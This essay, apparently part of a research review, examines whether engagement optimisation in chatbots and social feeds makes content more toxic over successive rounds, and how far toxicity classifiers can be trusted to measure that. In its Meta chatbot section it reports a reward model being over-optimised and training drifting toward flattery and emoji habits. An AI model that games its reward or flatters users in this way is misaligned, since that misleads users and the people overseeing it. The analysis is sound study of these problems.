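Breadth and depth each increased in seven of the eight releases, but only six releases increased both, not seven as Nie and colleagues report. If each release was compared with the previous version, the changes compound to about 21% more breadth and 74% more depth. Some of the increase came from new features, such as image generation in versions 9 and 10, and a seven-day test can't show whether the increase lasted. Even so, the results are fairly good evidence that engagement itself can grow over many rounds.

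Version 12 went wrong because the reward model was no longer a good guide to what users wanted. On users' conversations, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, the highest figure for any version. On conversations from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%, and real users engaged slightly less deeply. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised, and set a limit of 65% for later versions. They say those versions stayed within it, but their appendix lists 68.1% for version 14, which increased breadth more than any other version.

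This failure, which Meta discovered by testing on real users, is a reason for caution about the experiments with simulated audiences. A tweet that GPT-3.5 rates as more engaging may not engage people, in which case making it ruder would not benefit its author.

It is much harder to tell how harm changed. Nie and colleagues say they tracked safety metrics across the versions and conclude that safety improved, but none of the twelve measures in that part of the paper is a rate of toxic or unsafe replies. The violations they count are failures to follow a character's instructions, which fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. The other measures include needless refusals, preachiness, emojis and layout.

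The measures of tone show no growing hostility. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8. Needless refusals in users' conversations fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15 according to the appendix, but from over 20% to under 5% according to the main text. A chatbot that refuses less often may also agree to more requests it should refuse, and the paper doesn't report how often that happened.

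Meta used classifiers to remove unsafe conversations from the training data and to block unsafe replies. Each version also had to pass automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. But harm could rise slowly and still stay low enough for every version to pass, as may have happened with GPT-4's tweets under the self-check. The share of replies blocked in each version would better indicate whether the underlying model was getting worse.

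Toxicity may also be the wrong harm to look for in a chatbot designed for company, because people can easily leave a rude companion but may stay with one that flatters them. Nie and colleagues found that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or saying good night. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore learns to favour flattery, which was one reason they didn't optimise the chatbot directly for thumbs-up. Compulsive use is another possible harm. A 19% increase in depth could mean that people enjoyed the chatbot more or found it harder to stop, and Meta's engagement measures can't distinguish the two.

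A small emoji experiment shows that a habit can grow even when training doesn't directly reward it. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, yet the average number of emojis rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They think the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, and that training strengthened this tendency. The reward model may instead have given higher scores to warm replies, which came with more emojis. Rudeness might also spread through copying if the training conversations already contained it.

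The versions of Meta's chatbot seem to have built on one another mainly through data. Nie and colleagues describe starting training from the same Llama 3.1 70B model, with new conversations and updated reward models. Using prompts from the latest version's conversations rather than older ones increased depth by 10.6%. When Roe and colleagues restarted from the original model in each round, most traits stopped growing, but engagement with Meta's chatbot still grew, presumably because each round added new human judgements of which replies were more engaging. Restarting from the original model may therefore not stop harm from growing if the audience keeps rewarding it.

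## What happened on real platforms over the years

Meta published engagement results for eight successive releases of its chatbot. No social network seems to have published a similar record of how toxicity changed as it retrained its feed. The evidence on feeds comes from leaked documents, archives of old comments, records of what people watched, and automated accounts that imitate viewers. Much of this evidence covers periods in which the companies changed their rules.

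### Facebook's change of 2018

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" with friends and family over passive viewing. The fullest account is *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, by Wall Street Journal reporters Hagey and Horwitz (2021), who read internal company documents. The documents show that Facebook made the change partly because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and it feared that people might eventually leave. Zuckerberg publicly presented the change as a sacrifice that would reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

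Facebook measured its success with a point system. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or reshare 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people were connected. According to the television station KEYT, Facebook had surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries and found that they cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. The multipliers took these relationships into account, but the point system, as reported, did not distinguish angry comments from kind ones.

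That autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. The comments were worth as much as 480,000 likes in the ranking, before any multipliers, if they all counted as significant. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

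Political parties told Facebook much the same. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative, explicitly because of the algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

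All these witnesses had reasons to blame the algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a political party that has become nastier may want an excuse. But Facebook's own data scientists reached a similar conclusion, writing that toxicity, misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". The documents are good evidence for the part of premise 3 about creators changing what they post in response to what the ranking rewards.

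They are much weaker evidence of continuing growth. Facebook made one large change to its weights and creators adapted to it, which could produce a jump followed by a plateau. The Polish party's share of negative posts could rise by at most another 20 percentage points. The reported documents also don't include a monthly measure of toxicity. The closest is an estimate by an outside firm, Constella Intelligence, that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. The conflict and the ranking change overlapped, so this figure can't separate their effects.

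Facebook also began to undo parts of the formula. In spring 2020, it reduced a boost for civic and health posts that it expected to spread through chains of reshares. By September 2020, emoji reactions were worth between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. In August 2021, the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Facebook therefore had ways to reduce harm, but it didn't always use them. When its integrity team proposed extending the spring 2020 change to other subjects, Zuckerberg said he wouldn't launch it if it materially reduced the interactions the company was trying to increase.

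Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades. This is a fair answer to people who blame Facebook for polarisation in general, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint from Facebook's own staff that the change had made the platform angrier.

### Three decades of comments

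If engagement ranking had steadily made people ruder, we might expect today's platforms to be far more toxic than earlier forums. *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) covers about 500 million comments from eight platforms over 34 years. It counts a comment as toxic if its Perspective score is above 0.6. The ranges in the table cover the different topics sampled on each platform.

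| Platform | Years covered | Toxic share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Usenet | 1989–2005 | 5–9% |
| YouTube | 2006–2022 | 4–7% |
| Facebook | 2009–2017 | 4–6% |
| Twitter | 2010–2023 | 7–8% |
| Voat | 2013–2020 | 10–19% |
| Gab | 2016–2018 | 13% |
| Telegram | 2017–2022 | 2–12% |
| Reddit | 2018–2022 | 1–9% |

Usenet, a decentralised system of discussion groups dating from 1979, had no engagement ranking, yet its comments were about as toxic as Twitter's. Toxicity was highest on Voat and Gab, which did little moderation. A site's rules and who joins it therefore seem to affect toxicity more than the decade does.

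This comparison still doesn't show whether toxicity grew. Each figure pools all the years of a dataset, so it would not reveal a rise within one platform. The Facebook data end in July 2017, six months before the company changed its ranking. Moderators on the large platforms also delete abuse, so people may have written more toxic comments there than the archive contains.

Avalle and colleagues found persistent patterns in how conversations develop. On almost every platform, longer conversations contained a larger share of toxic comments. Within a conversation, that share stayed about level from beginning to end, so long threads seem to be more toxic throughout. Avalle and colleagues suggest that controversial subjects make conversations both longer and more hostile. Consistent with this, longer threads brought together people who disagreed more, on the datasets where they could estimate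 people's politics.

Given these patterns, readers could see more toxicity even if people kept writing the same comments. Suppose that 5% of comments in short threads are toxic and 8% in long ones. If a ranker that rewards comments raises the long threads' share of all reading from 20% to 60%, the toxic share of what people read rises from 5.6% to 6.8%. The archive would show no change, because it records comments, not views. It would also miss the opposite case, in which a platform hides its worst threads and readers see less toxicity. Avalle and colleagues acknowledge that they can't account for people who read without commenting, some of whom may have been put off joining in by toxicity.

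In *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, Blumer and Kleinberg (2024) followed the same users over time, analysing nearly 500 million comments from Reddit and Wikipedia over 14 years. Before 2013, users of both sites tended to become less toxic the longer they had been there, but after 2013 they tended to become more toxic.

Premise 3 predicts the later trend on Reddit, but the same trend appeared on Wikipedia, where no engagement ranker chooses which discussions editors see. This makes Wikipedia a rough control and suggests that at least part of the change had a cause common to both sites. However, different processes may have produced the trend on each site, since the most active users were the most toxic as a group on Reddit, while the least active were on Wikipedia.

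Toxicity can also rise over each user's time on a site while the site's average stays flat, if the most toxic users leave and less toxic newcomers replace them.

### YouTube: following people and following recommendations

Early critics of YouTube described something closer to growth over rounds. They claimed its recommender led people step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones, for instance from factual videos about the flu vaccine to anti-vaccination conspiracy theories. There are examples of almost anything on a site with about two billion users, so researchers tried to measure how often the recommender did this.

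*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and West, 2019) used more than 72 million comments to track users across 349 channels. It found that users consistently moved from milder channels to more extreme ones, and that a large percentage of the audience for the "Alt-right", a far-right movement, had previously followed the milder channels.

That percentage is a poor measure of the average viewer's risk. Suppose that 1,000 people comment on mild channels and 50 of them later move to an extreme channel with 100 commenters. Half of the extreme audience came from the mild channels, but only 5% of the mild audience moved. Comment histories are especially useful for studying growth because they cover years, but they can't show whether a recommendation, a friend or a news story prompted the move.

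*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used the desktop browsing histories of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019, which include people who never comment. The far-right share of watch time rose 76%, from 0.17% to 0.30%. News of all kinds also rose, from 8% to 11% of watch time, so the far-right share of news viewing went from about 2.1% to 2.7%. The number of people who mainly watched far-right news fell slightly after the end of 2016.

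The growth over four years was small, and the researchers warn against extrapolating it. When they looked for signs that recommendations had caused it, they found that far-right videos were no more common late in a viewing session than earlier. An increase would have suggested that the recommender was pushing people towards the far right. Viewers of far-right videos were also about three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right news sites elsewhere on the web.

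About 36% of far-right views came straight after another YouTube video, and another 8% came from YouTube's homepage, which is also a list of recommendations. Recommendations could therefore have prompted 44% of the views. Hosseinmardi and colleagues counted the homepage among the other sources, which makes the evidence on how people arrived look more reassuring than it is.

A flat trend within sessions also doesn't rule out the slower loop, which works through retraining. If retraining made the recommender slightly worse every month, far-right videos could become more common in every session without being concentrated at the end of any of them.

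Audits isolate the recommender's effect by replacing the viewer with an automated account. Early audits mostly used accounts with no viewing history (*Systematic review*, 2022), so they missed the personalisation that a feedback loop needs. In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022), Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues gave 100,000 accounts a history by having each watch 100 videos of one political leaning. Each account then started from a random political video and followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times.

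Accounts with a right-wing history ended up with 1.37 times as much right-wing content as at the start, a rise from 20% to about 27%. The researchers had picked the starting videos at random, a fifth from each of five political categories, so the rise shows that YouTube responded to the accounts' history. To show growth, later recommendations should be compared with the first one.

They also reported that the right-wing videos became more extreme, from 0.78 to 0.83 on a scale that ends at 1. The scale is based on which prominent partisans the people who shared a video follow on Twitter. A score of 0.78 means that about 89% of those partisans are conservative, and 0.83 means about 92%. In the published version, retitled *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) found no meaningful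 increase in extremity. They did find that a growing proportion of the recommendations came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-leaning accounts.

An account that always follows recommendations shows where the recommender leads, but a real viewer might have chosen something worse. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) compared YouTube's recommendations with a real person's choices. Four bots first watched the same 60 videos from the person's history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that history, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations by simple rules.

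The bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched, and the difference was largest for heavy viewers of far-right content. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a moderate person had watched. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, although a few remained on the homepage after 90. Viewers can therefore largely change their recommendations by changing what they watch, which is some evidence against the idea that the recommender shows increasingly partisan videos whatever they watch.

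Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the difference between person and bot to the person's own preferences. But the person had already been using YouTube, and earlier recommendations may have helped form those preferences. The experiment therefore estimates the effect of following the recommender from that point on, excluding any earlier influence on the person's tastes.

They also report that the difference didn't change as the bots went through more videos. The published coefficient is 0.000 per video, but the unrounded value could be as high as 0.0005. Over 60 videos that could add up to 0.03, about the size of the baseline difference (0.016 to 0.047), so the rounded figure doesn't rule out a meaningful trend.

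More importantly, the bots packed several months of viewing into two or three days. This could test how the recommender responds to a longer history, but it gave little chance to observe the effect of months of retraining, because taking more steps with one version of a ranker does not add rounds of training. The same limitation applies to the 20-step trails and to *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), in which people chose up to five videos from slanted or balanced recommendations.

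The early claims are also hard to test because YouTube changed its recommender in 2019. The company said the change cut watch time for borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. The bots ran in 2023, so the recommender they tested may have promoted much less of this content than the one critics had complained about. Hosseinmardi and colleagues believe it is impossible to recreate the old one.

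### The whistleblowers of 2026

In March 2026, the BBC published accounts from more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders at large social media companies. An engineer at Meta told the BBC's Marianna Spring and Mike Radford that senior managers had told him to allow more "borderline" content, such as misogyny and conspiracy theories, to compete with TikTok. He said the reason given was that "the stock price is down" (quoted in OSNews, *Meta and TikTok let harmful content rise after evidence outrage drove engagement*).

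The Romanian newspaper Jurnalul summarised the investigation in *Dezvăluiri explozive din culisele social media*. Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, said the company launched Instagram's short-video service, Reels, in 2020 without enough safeguards. Internal research found that bullying, hate speech and violent content were more common in comments on Reels. A TikTok employee said moderators could no longer keep up with the number of cases, and that material involving terrorism and abuse was increasing.

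Meta answered that "any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong", according to Ground News. TikTok said the claims misrepresented how its moderation works.

If the engineer is right, harmful content rose because managers loosened a filter to compete for engagement, and the ranker needn't have learnt anything. This matters for premise 4 because the toy models hold moderation constant, whereas a company that is losing users may choose to loosen it. The Reels finding compares Reels with other products, so it concerns the level of harm and not its growth. Nobody has published the figures that would show whether views of toxic content rose from year to year.

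### Other causes of a rising or falling trend

Like loosened filters, removals complicate platform histories, because they change which videos researchers can study. In the American browsing data, about 20% of the videos were no longer available when Hosseinmardi and colleagues looked them up, including everything from the conspiracy channel Infowars. If extreme videos from earlier years are the most likely to be missing, the past will look milder than it was and a flat trend will appear to rise. The researchers used a classifier to guess the labels for the missing videos, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

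User turnover can change the share of toxic posts over time even if no individual user's behaviour changes. For example, a site might have 90 polite users, with 2% of their posts toxic, and 10 rude users, with 20% of theirs toxic. If everyone posts equally often, 3.8% of all posts are toxic. If half of the polite users then leave, the share rises to 5.3%.

A change of ownership can alter a platform's rules, staff and users at once. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company stopped enforcing its policy on misleading COVID-19 claims within about a month, and it has since changed its ranking weights several times, most recently in 2026. Wars and elections are another source of change. Toxicity scores can also shift if the company behind a classifier updates it without notice.

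### Keeping some users on an older ranker

A platform could avoid most of these problems with a long-term holdout, which means keeping a randomly chosen group of users on an older version of the ranker while everyone else gets the updates. Both groups would experience the same news and ownership. The platform would apply the same moderation to both, score all posts with one fixed classifier, and compare the toxic share of views every month. If retraining makes feeds more toxic, that share should become higher in the updated group than in the holdout, and changes in the gap over time would show whether the effect keeps growing.

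The simplest version has a flaw, because an old ranker goes stale. It knows nothing of new slang or this month's scandal, so it may show less toxicity merely because it is worse at predicting engagement. Three groups would separate the two effects:

| Group | How the platform updates the ranker |
|---|---|
| Normal | Retrains it on responses to posts that the ranker chose |
| Loop cut | Retrains it equally often on responses to randomly chosen posts |
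| Frozen | Doesn't retrain it |

The loop-cut group's ranker is kept up to date with events, but its training data don't depend on its earlier choices. The difference in toxicity between the normal and loop-cut groups estimates the effect of the feedback loop in retraining. The difference between the loop-cut and frozen groups estimates the effect of keeping the ranker up to date. The platform would need to give the normal and loop-cut rankers equal amounts of data, or one might perform better just because it had more.

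With a fourth group, for whom the ranker ignores recent clicks, the platform could also measure the faster loop, in which viewers' clicks change their later recommendations without any retraining. The holdout would still not capture changes in what creators write unless, as with the control runs discussed earlier, the platform assigned whole communities to each ranker, perhaps by language.

If the toxic share of views averages 6% and varies between users with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an experiment needs about 17,000 users in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 percentage points. That is a modest number for a platform. Randomising whole communities instead of individual users would take many more people, because members of a community resemble one another.

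Large platforms already run ranking experiments at this scale or larger. Facebook's tests of August 2018 compared time spent, comments and daily use, and some tests have involved hundreds of millions of people, according to Ground News's summary of the BBC investigation. Outsiders can't run long-running versions of these experiments because they control neither the ranker nor its training data. In 2022, Stray and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, Google and Spotify, listed the causal effects of recommenders among the field's open problems.

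Without a company's help, researchers can come closest by building the comparison themselves. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026) used automated accounts to record what TikTok recommended, then calculated what the accounts would have seen if recommendations had depended only on visible engagement figures, such as likes and shares. The study examined partisan balance, but the same method, repeated every month with toxicity scores and a chronological feed as the comparison, would show whether amplification of toxic content was rising, though not whether retraining was the cause.

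## How far toxicity classifiers can be trusted

Nobody can read millions of posts, so tracking toxicity over months or rounds requires a classifier, and classifiers make mistakes. Mistakes that change from round to round matter most for a claim about growth.

### What a score means

To build a toxicity classifier, engineers collect comments, ask people to label the toxic ones, and train a model to predict those labels from the text. The best-known example is Perspective, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Wu and Resnick (2024) point out in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* that its training comments came from forums such as Wikipedia and the New York Times. A high score is therefore a prediction that a particular group of raters would call a text toxic if they read it in that sort of forum.

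Those raters didn't quite apply the published definition of toxicity. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but raters could mark a comment as toxic on either ground alone. A friendly joke containing a swear word could count as toxic even if nobody would leave over it.

A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the text has an 80% chance of being called toxic by people. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of comments of which half were toxic, a much larger share than in ordinary feeds. Suppose that 80% were the right figure for such a set. In a feed where 2% of posts are toxic, a post with the same score would have only a 7.5% chance of being toxic, because many more harmless posts could have received that score by mistake. If the toxic share rose to 4%, the chance would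 be 14%. The same score can therefore correspond to different chances of toxicity in different rounds of optimisation.

Most researchers choose a threshold and count everything above it as toxic. Kalra set the Perspective threshold at 0.2, Avalle and colleagues at 0.6 and Nextdoor at 0.7, so their percentages aren't comparable. A threshold of 0.7 also counts a post scoring 0.71 the same as one scoring 0.99, although the first is more likely to be a false positive. If later rounds of optimisation produce many posts just above the threshold, the number of flagged posts will rise faster than toxicity does.

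### How mistakes distort growth

Two numbers describe a classifier's mistakes at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of toxic posts that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless posts that it leaves unflagged. Together they determine what a researcher observes:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The table uses a sensitivity of 0.80. The false-positive rate (1 minus the specificity) is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags.

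| Situation | True share | False-positive rate | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 2% | 5% | 6.5% |
| Later round, toxicity has doubled | 4% | 5% | 8.0% |
| Later round, only the error rate has changed | 2% | 8% | 9.4% |

The share of posts flagged as toxic rises by only 23% when toxicity doubles, but by 45% when toxicity stays the same and the classifier wrongly flags more harmless posts. False positives have such a large effect because harmless posts outnumber toxic ones by 49 to 1. Even in the first round, three quarters of the flagged posts are harmless.

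A toxicity classifier can be highly accurate and still lead to wrong conclusions. On a feed where 2% of posts are toxic, a classifier that flagged nothing would be 98% accurate. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) tested the Perspective classifier on comments that people had also labelled, and found it 92% accurate. But when the paper used Perspective's labels in statistical models, one model showed a relationship that didn't exist and another missed a real one.

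Comparisons between groups at the same time are safer. In the browser experiment, one classifier scored both groups' posts over the same weeks, so new slang would have affected both. The Toxicity Growth Rate is much more exposed to classifier error. *LCO* calculates it from raw Perspective scores, which avoids choosing a threshold, but a trajectory would count as growing even if each new draft only added an exclamation mark that raised its score by 0.001.

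### Correcting the count

If a researcher knows the error rates, she can work backwards from what she observes:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first round in the table, this gives (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75, or 2%. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade text, and shows that raw counts are too high when the true share is low and too low when it is high. With the error rates above, raw counts switch from too high to too low at a true share of 20%, so they would exaggerate toxicity on most platforms.

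The correction needs accurate error rates. Setting the specificity at 0.96 instead of 0.95 raises the estimate for the first round from 2% to 3.3%, and setting it at 0.94 lowers the estimate to 0.7%. The closer the denominator is to zero, the more the formula magnifies such errors. If the denominator is zero, the classifier is no better than guessing and the formula is undefined.

It also gives a negative estimate when the observed share is below the false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had this problem when it used GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments by different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. The model's specificity was 0.968, which means a false-positive rate of 3.2%, so the paper sets the estimate to zero whenever the observed share is below 3.2%.

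The most serious problem for studies of growth is that a classifier's error rates can change. In the last row of the table, the true share is still 2%, but a researcher who corrects the observed 9.4% with the old specificity of 0.95 gets 5.9%. The correction increases the false rise from 45% to nearly 200%.

Other methods assume that a given score always means the same probability of being toxic, even if the error rates change. Wu and Resnick simulated what happens when researchers make the wrong assumption. In one simulation, the true toxic share rose from 20% to 60%, but a method that assumed constant probabilities estimated a final share of only 24%. In another, the true share rose only from 31% to 33%, but a method that assumed constant error rates estimated a final share of 98%.

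Both of those results came from weak classifiers. With strong ones, the wrong assumption gave estimates of 53% and 63% when the true figure was 60%. A strong classifier therefore helps even when a correction is available, because the estimate depends less on the correction being right.

### Why repeated optimisation is a hard case

Engineers test a classifier on a particular set of texts, and each round of optimisation can make the posts less like those texts. A tweet that a language model has rewritten ten times may have little in common with the Wikipedia comments used to train Perspective.

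*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge can reverse a comparison between two models if it marks one less accurately than the other. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and a third model judged which answers were correct. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both models' results with the same set of error rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind, and the true difference was well outside the confidence interval.

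A judge that marks one model's answers less accurately than another's could also misjudge text from round 10 more often than text from round 1, although a biology exam is very different from a quarrel on social media.

Emphasis is one likely source of changing classifier errors. Someone who wants a dull notice about library hours to attract attention might write "WAKE UP! They are KILLING our library!!!" This insults nobody in particular, but it shares capitals, exclamation marks and violent words with posts that do, so a classifier may mistake it for toxic. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, found that models imitating real users of X overused partisan hashtags, emojis and emotionally charged phrases. Some of the extra toxicity they measured in the models' replies may be such emphasis. A control run wouldn't remove the problem, because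 plain rewriting doesn't encourage a model to add emphasis.

Classifiers can also miss hostility that is politely worded, such as a neighbour's comment that a certain family "might feel more at home somewhere else". Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech, which readers recognise only from background knowledge. On tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective's F1 score for political incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. (F1 is 1 if a classifier finds every uncivil tweet and flags nothing else.) If a platform penalises open insults, people have a reason to switch to insinuation, and measured toxicity can fall while the hostility continues.

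A toxicity score also becomes a poor measure once it is used to choose between outputs. Suppose a model writes five equally rude drafts whose correct score is 0.20, and the classifier's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the five scores will be about 0.14 on average. A system that always picks the lowest-scoring draft therefore cuts measured toxicity by nearly 30%, even though that draft is as rude as the others. *LCO*'s constraint method has this weakness, as noted earlier.

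Hartmann and colleagues describe a larger version of this problem. Developers have used Perspective both to remove toxic text from language models' training data and to test how toxic those models are. If Perspective doesn't recognise some kind of abuse, the abuse stays in the training data and the test misses it too.

### Perspective's changing scores

A classifier's scores for the same text can change over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored a widely used set of about 100,000 text prompts that other researchers had scored with Perspective by September 2020. When they rescored the set in February 2023, the number of prompts above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. (They call this a 49% decrease, but these counts give 46%.) Anyone who had scored round 1 in 2020 and round 10 in 2023 could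 have reported that toxicity nearly halved, even if the text was the same in both rounds.

Scores also changed over shorter periods. HELM, a public benchmark that compares language models, had been running for only about six months when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its results. Of its 37 models, 13 got different scores and 24 changed places in the ranking, with one OpenAI model moving from 35th to 23rd. The average worst-case score for UDDIA, a method of making models less toxic published a few months earlier, dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the change.

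These shifts tend to make new methods look better than they are. Researchers often compared new scores for their own method with a rival's published scores, which came from an earlier version of Perspective that tended to give the same text higher toxicity scores.

Jigsaw had good reasons to keep updating the model. According to *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020), Perspective gave "I am a man" a score of 0.20 and "I am a woman" 0.42 in August 2017, but had improved a great deal three years later. An update that makes every score more accurate can still invalidate comparisons between scores from before and after it.

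Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective still flags African-American English, reclaimed slurs and content about gay and transgender people too often. It rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Outsiders can't find the cause of these biases, because Jigsaw never documented who the raters were.

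Even a constant bias can create a false trend if the mix of users changes. Suppose 2% of posts in each of two dialects are toxic, and a classifier catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 4% of harmless posts in the majority's dialect and 10% in the minority's. If the minority's share of posts grows from 10% to 40%, the share of posts flagged as toxic rises from 6.1% to 7.9%. A researcher might conclude that the platform was becoming more toxic when only its mix of users had changed.

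Text length can have a similar effect. Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. If comments get longer over the years, Perspective will miss more of the insults near the end.

### The closure of Perspective

Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and "less demand for a standalone tool", and says the company won't help users move to another one. After that, nobody will be able to use Perspective to rescore old text or check a published result. That includes the growth rates in *LCO*, unless somebody has kept the scores.

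Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to study what people write online in 50. Their main lesson is that a research field should own its measurement tools. They want a successor that has fixed versions researchers can cite, a clear statement of what it measures, separate results for every language, and a score that reflects how far people disagree. They also want it to take account of who is speaking to whom, and to be open to outside audit, independent of the companies whose systems it evaluates, and funded by more than one institution.

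This is a position paper, so it doesn't test whether anyone could build such a tool at a reasonable cost. Hartmann and colleagues concede that Perspective's faults are so well known partly because Jigsaw published a lot about them. Closed competitors may be worse. They have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, so researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts and see where its scores differ.

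### What could replace it

The most used open alternative is Detoxify, which several of the studies described earlier relied on. Anyone can download it and keep using the same version, so silent updates aren't a problem. But its makers trained it on data released by Jigsaw, so it reflects much of Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, while Perspective covers eighteen. According to its documentation, it scores swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

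OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but it can change the underlying model without changing the name, as Jigsaw did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that take a written definition of harm as part of the prompt. Researchers can therefore specify what they mean by toxicity, but two teams that use different prompts are measuring toxicity differently. According to Hartmann and colleagues, no existing classifier is both reproducible and clear about what it measures.

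General-purpose language models can also rate toxicity. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) used two small models, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemma 3, to rate posts on X about American immigration for toxicity on a scale of 1 to 5. It reports a reasonably strong correlation with human ratings. But a correlation across posts doesn't show that the models' errors stayed the same from month to month, which a study of growing toxicity needs to establish.

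Newer models can be quite accurate. In the study of scientific reviewers, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. If it did equally well on toxicity, it would flag 4.9% of the posts in a feed where 2% were toxic, and nearly two thirds of its flags would be wrong. That would be better than the classifier in the earlier table, but the results would still need correcting.

Other judges do much worse. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that checked the work of AI agents handling customers' transactions, and estimates that the model caught about a fifth of the kinds of defect. In one batch it flagged nothing, though human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Correcting the result cannot help there, because the formula gives zero or less whenever the observed share is zero.

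The human checks in *Moloch's Bargain* look more encouraging at first. El and Zou compared their GPT-4o judges with human labels on 20 examples for each of five harms, and got F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.91. The weakest judge missed four of the ten posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour. The judge for disinformation in social media posts correctly classified nine of ten harmful examples and nine of ten harmless ones.

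However, twenty examples are far too few for harms this rare. The judge wrongly flagged one of the ten harmless posts, which implies a false-positive rate of 10%, but it flagged only 1.7% of Qwen's posts before training and 4.8% afterwards. The correction formula turns those figures into −10.4% and −6.5%, which are impossible. The real false-positive rate must have been far lower, but ten posts are too few to show how much lower.

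It is also possible that El and Zou chose the examples by the judge's verdict, ten flagged and ten unflagged, since they describe selecting the examples before labelling them. One in ten of the unflagged posts would then contain disinformation. At those rates, the true share would be about 11% before training and 14% after, and the headline increase of 188.6% would shrink to about 22%. The increase in percentage points would change much less, from 3.1 to 2.5. Ten examples are too few to support the 22% figure either, but the headline ratio clearly depends on an error rate that nobody has measured well.

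### Making the measurements comparable

Researchers can do a lot about these problems, and the cheapest steps should come first.

Researchers should first freeze the classifier by downloading an open model and recording its exact version, the threshold and, for a language model, the full prompt and settings. They can't freeze a classifier they can only reach through a company's website, however accurate it is.

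Next, researchers should keep the text from every round and score it all together with the frozen version of the classifier. For studies still running, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a control set of texts and rescoring it each time new results arrive. If the control scores have changed, all the texts need rescoring. Anyone with an unfinished study that uses Perspective has until the end of December to score the texts.

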